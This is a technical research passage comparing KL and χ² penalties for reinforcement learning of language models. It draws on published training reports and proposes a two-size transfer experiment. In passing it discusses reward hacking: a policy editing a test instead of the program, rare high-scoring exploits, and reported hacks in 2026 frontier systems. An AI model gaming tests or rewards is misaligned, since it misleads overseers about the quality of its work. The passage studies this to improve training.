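Long responses make it hard even to apply the same χ² penalty. The χPO theorem and most of the experiments above use the probability ratio of a whole response. Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 on reasoning tasks with responses of up to 64,000 tokens. If the policy drifts from the reference by 0.001 nats per token over a response of that length, the total KL is 64 nats, and the average ratio is at least e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. This penalty would overwhelm any reward unless β were extremely small.

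A developer could clip the ratio, soften the penalty or apply χ² to each token separately. Each choice changes what the penalty restrains, so the original penalty's success with short summaries wouldn't show that the modified one works. With a per-token penalty, a drift of 0.001 nats is so small that changing the divergence has almost the same effect as changing β. The choice of divergence would matter mainly at the few tokens where the policy changes a lot, such as where it starts editing a test instead of the program being tested.

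Longer runs also encounter rarer exploits, because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the policy has produced. Suppose a run samples 1,000 responses per step and an exploit initially appears in one of every million responses. A run of 100 steps has about a 90% chance of missing it unless training makes it more common. A run of 3,000 steps would produce it about three times on average, even if its probability never rose. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. A short experiment may therefore miss the rare, high-scoring responses for which χ² should have its largest advantage.

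Tool use adds situations that small text experiments leave out. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents, and Zhipu AI built more than 10,000 environments for GLM-5 from software engineering tasks and other sources. An agent's commands change files, tests and web pages, and a penalty on its text measures those changes only indirectly. When Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 as an agent, only the tokens the model wrote counted towards the loss. A command that deletes the wrong file could add almost nothing to a token-level KL or χ² penalty if the reference model was also likely to write it.

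An occupancy penalty might do better, as it did in the simulated control tasks, although states made up of files and web pages are much harder to compare than positions in a simulator. Runs with tools are therefore another reason to question the usual KL penalty, but not a reason to choose χ² specifically.

### KL penalties in published training runs

Several developers have stopped using a KL penalty for some tasks, according to technical reports from 2025 and 2026. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI says that removing the penalty allows less restricted updates and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". The table adds the four other projects introduced above. All of these reports describe large runs except *Aryabhata 2*, which used two graphics processors for training.

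| Report | KL penalty | Rewards | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5* | None for reasoning | Mostly checkable answers | None with the description of the change |
| *Olmo 3* | None | Verifiers for math and general tasks | Less restricted updates |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Kept, with strength varying by domain | Rules for reasoning and agents, model judges for general tasks | Domains benefit from different strengths |
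| *GLM-5* | None for reasoning | Pass-or-fail outcomes | Faster improvement |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | Accuracy multiplied by format | Not enough memory for a reference model |

Three of the stated reasons for dropping the penalty concern speed, freedom to update or memory. Only *Olmo 3* mentions overoptimization, and much of its training used checkable answers, which are harder to overoptimize against than a learned reward. DeepSeek found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, but its account of the KL term gives no coefficient for any domain. We can't tell from these descriptions how widely the developers searched over β.

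Setting β to zero gives the same objective under every divergence. If using no penalty is the best choice for reverse KL on a math task, χ² can do better only if it beats training without a penalty at some positive β. None of the descriptions above includes such a test. Like the results of Sun and colleagues, these descriptions give developers a reason to include β = 0 in every sweep.

A run without a KL penalty still has other restraints. In GLM-5's reasoning training, Zhipu AI clipped the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one at 0.8 and 1.28. It also discarded tokens whose probabilities in the training and text-generating programs differed by more than a factor of two. *GLM-5* uses β for this factor, not for the weight of a KL penalty. DeepSeek left out low-scoring responses on which the current policy had moved too far from the policy that wrote them.

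DeepSeek also corrected the K3 estimate, which otherwise acts as a forward KL penalty when used in the loss. If a token's probability has fallen to 1% of its reference value, the uncorrected K3 pushes it back up with a weight of 99. DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the response was sampled. If the policy hasn't changed since sampling, this reduces the weight to 4.6, the absolute value of ln 0.01, and gives the correct reverse KL gradient for that token. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the original estimate can cause noisy updates and unstable training. Better results after dropping an uncorrected K3 penalty would therefore tell a developer little about reverse KL.

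The penalty may do more than prevent overoptimization. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective depends only on the expected reward and not on the original model, which allows forgetting. A policy that always gives one memorized proof can then score as well as a policy with many valid proofs. In small-scale experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training when there was no KL penalty and the reward arrived only at the end of a task. The penalty tested there, with a strength of 0.04, measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch, so it limited how far the policy could move while reusing old data.

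Large developers have found other ways to limit forgetting. DeepSeek trained on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 in several stages and found that later stages could erode earlier skills. Its last step was on-policy distillation, in which the model learned to match checkpoints from the earlier stages on text that it wrote itself. This method commonly minimizes reverse KL from the student to the teacher, so the last step of training can use the same divergence with a better reference model.

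For tasks with learned rewards, these developers put much of their effort into the reward. Zhipu AI used fixed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques to train GLM-4.5 to follow instructions. Over roughly 1,000 steps, scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose along with the reward, and Zhipu AI saw no clear evidence of reward hacking. This suggests that a better reward can postpone overoptimization, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty, and scores might still have peaked with longer training.

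Developers themselves extrapolate from small experiments. Zhipu AI justified its choices for GLM-4.5 with training curves from a smaller model, because small runs allow faster and more precise comparisons. Those curves also come from runs that worked well enough to become part of a published method. All the large runs in the table produced open-weight models, so they may not represent what developers of closed models do.

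Developers and outside evaluators documented reward hacking in frontier systems in 2026, but these reports don't show whether the choice of divergence mattered. Each describes a model from one training process, with no copy trained the same way under another penalty. Isolating the effect of the divergence would require comparing two such copies, each at its best settings or both at equal measured drift. It's also unclear from a hack alone whether the penalty, a flawed reward or too much training caused it. Even a complete count of incidents would favor whichever penalty developers happened to use on easier tasks.

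### The smallest useful test of transfer

The smallest test uses two sizes of one model family, such as Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. It can show whether a result holds after a twentyfold increase in size, but not how the effect changes in between. The experimenters should use the same prompts, training program and response limit for both models. A limit of 200 tokens would keep whole-response χ² feasible to estimate, although rare responses would still make the estimate noisy.

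For every proxy reward model, the reference policy of each size would generate 20,000 pairs of responses. A strong judge model from another family would estimate how likely each response is to win, and the experimenters would draw the label at random with that probability. The random draw would make the labels noisy, and using a judge from another family would reduce the errors it shares with the proxy. The proxies would have 1.5 billion parameters at both policy sizes, so that only the size of the policy changes.

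The experiment would compare two penalties, reverse KL and the sum of χ² and reverse KL. Both must be applied at the same place in the program, and each needs a gradient that matches its named divergence. If the χ² part requires a cap, the experimenters should fix it before the main runs and report how often the policy reaches it. At each policy size, they would tune on one proxy, trying six values of β for each penalty, with each value three times the last. Running every setting at two learning rates would take 24 runs. The penalties can share two more runs with β = 0, one at each learning rate, for a total of 26.

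The main comparison would use 12 new proxy reward models at each size, each trained on its own set of pairs. The experimenters would train one policy per penalty against each proxy, using the penalty's tuned setting, and choose the best checkpoint on a separate set of prompts. This adds 24 runs, for a total of 50 at each size. Training the policies against the same proxy cancels much of the variation between reward models. Across three repeated runs by Ackermann and colleagues, the KL penalty's win rate had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the difference between gradient regularization and KL and 3.4 for the difference between resets and KL.

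For each of the 12 pairs of policies at each size, the judge model would compare answers to 1,000 fresh prompts, and people would compare answers to 500 of them. Suppose the true gap varies between proxies with a standard deviation of 3 points. Sampling error from 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which brings the combined standard deviation to 3.4. With 12 pairs, the judge model's comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 3 points at either size, and the human comparisons would give the same chance of detecting a gap of about 3.3 points. People would make 6,000 comparisons per size, or 12,000 in total.

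If the judge found no gap at a given model size, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 points in each direction. Testing whether the gap changes with model size takes more data because both estimates are noisy. This design could detect a change of about 4 points between the smaller and larger models. It could therefore rule out a large benefit that appears only at scale, but not a 1-point improvement.

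The human comparisons also test the synthetic judge. If people clearly prefer the χ² policies but the judge scores them about the same as the reverse KL policies, the judge may share errors with the proxies. If the judge favors the χ² policies but people show no preference, that would suggest the judge exaggerated the advantage of χ². Raters should not know which penalty produced each answer, and they need enough time to check facts, because a hurried comparison might reward the same superficial features that the proxy does.

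The β values in the tuning runs are a factor of three apart, so the test of tolerance described earlier needs no extra runs. The experimenters can compare the policies at equal drift by measuring every checkpoint, as in the matched-budget protocol.

The runs at 32 billion parameters also need checks for engineering faults. While training GLM-5, Zhipu AI found that a non-deterministic operation for selecting parts of the context could ruin performance within a few steps. A fault like that could affect only one run in a pair and look like a failure of that run's divergence penalty. Repeating each collapsed run with the same settings and a different seed would help to distinguish the two causes, provided the experimenters do this for both methods and still report the original result.

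Half of the 100 policy runs use the larger model, which makes the experiment expensive for a university but still small compared with a frontier training program. If χ² performs best, the next runs should replace the reward model halfway through training with one trained on fresh labels for each policy's outputs. Frontier training differs from the small experiments in other ways too, but fresh labels are the difference most likely to erase χ²'s advantage.
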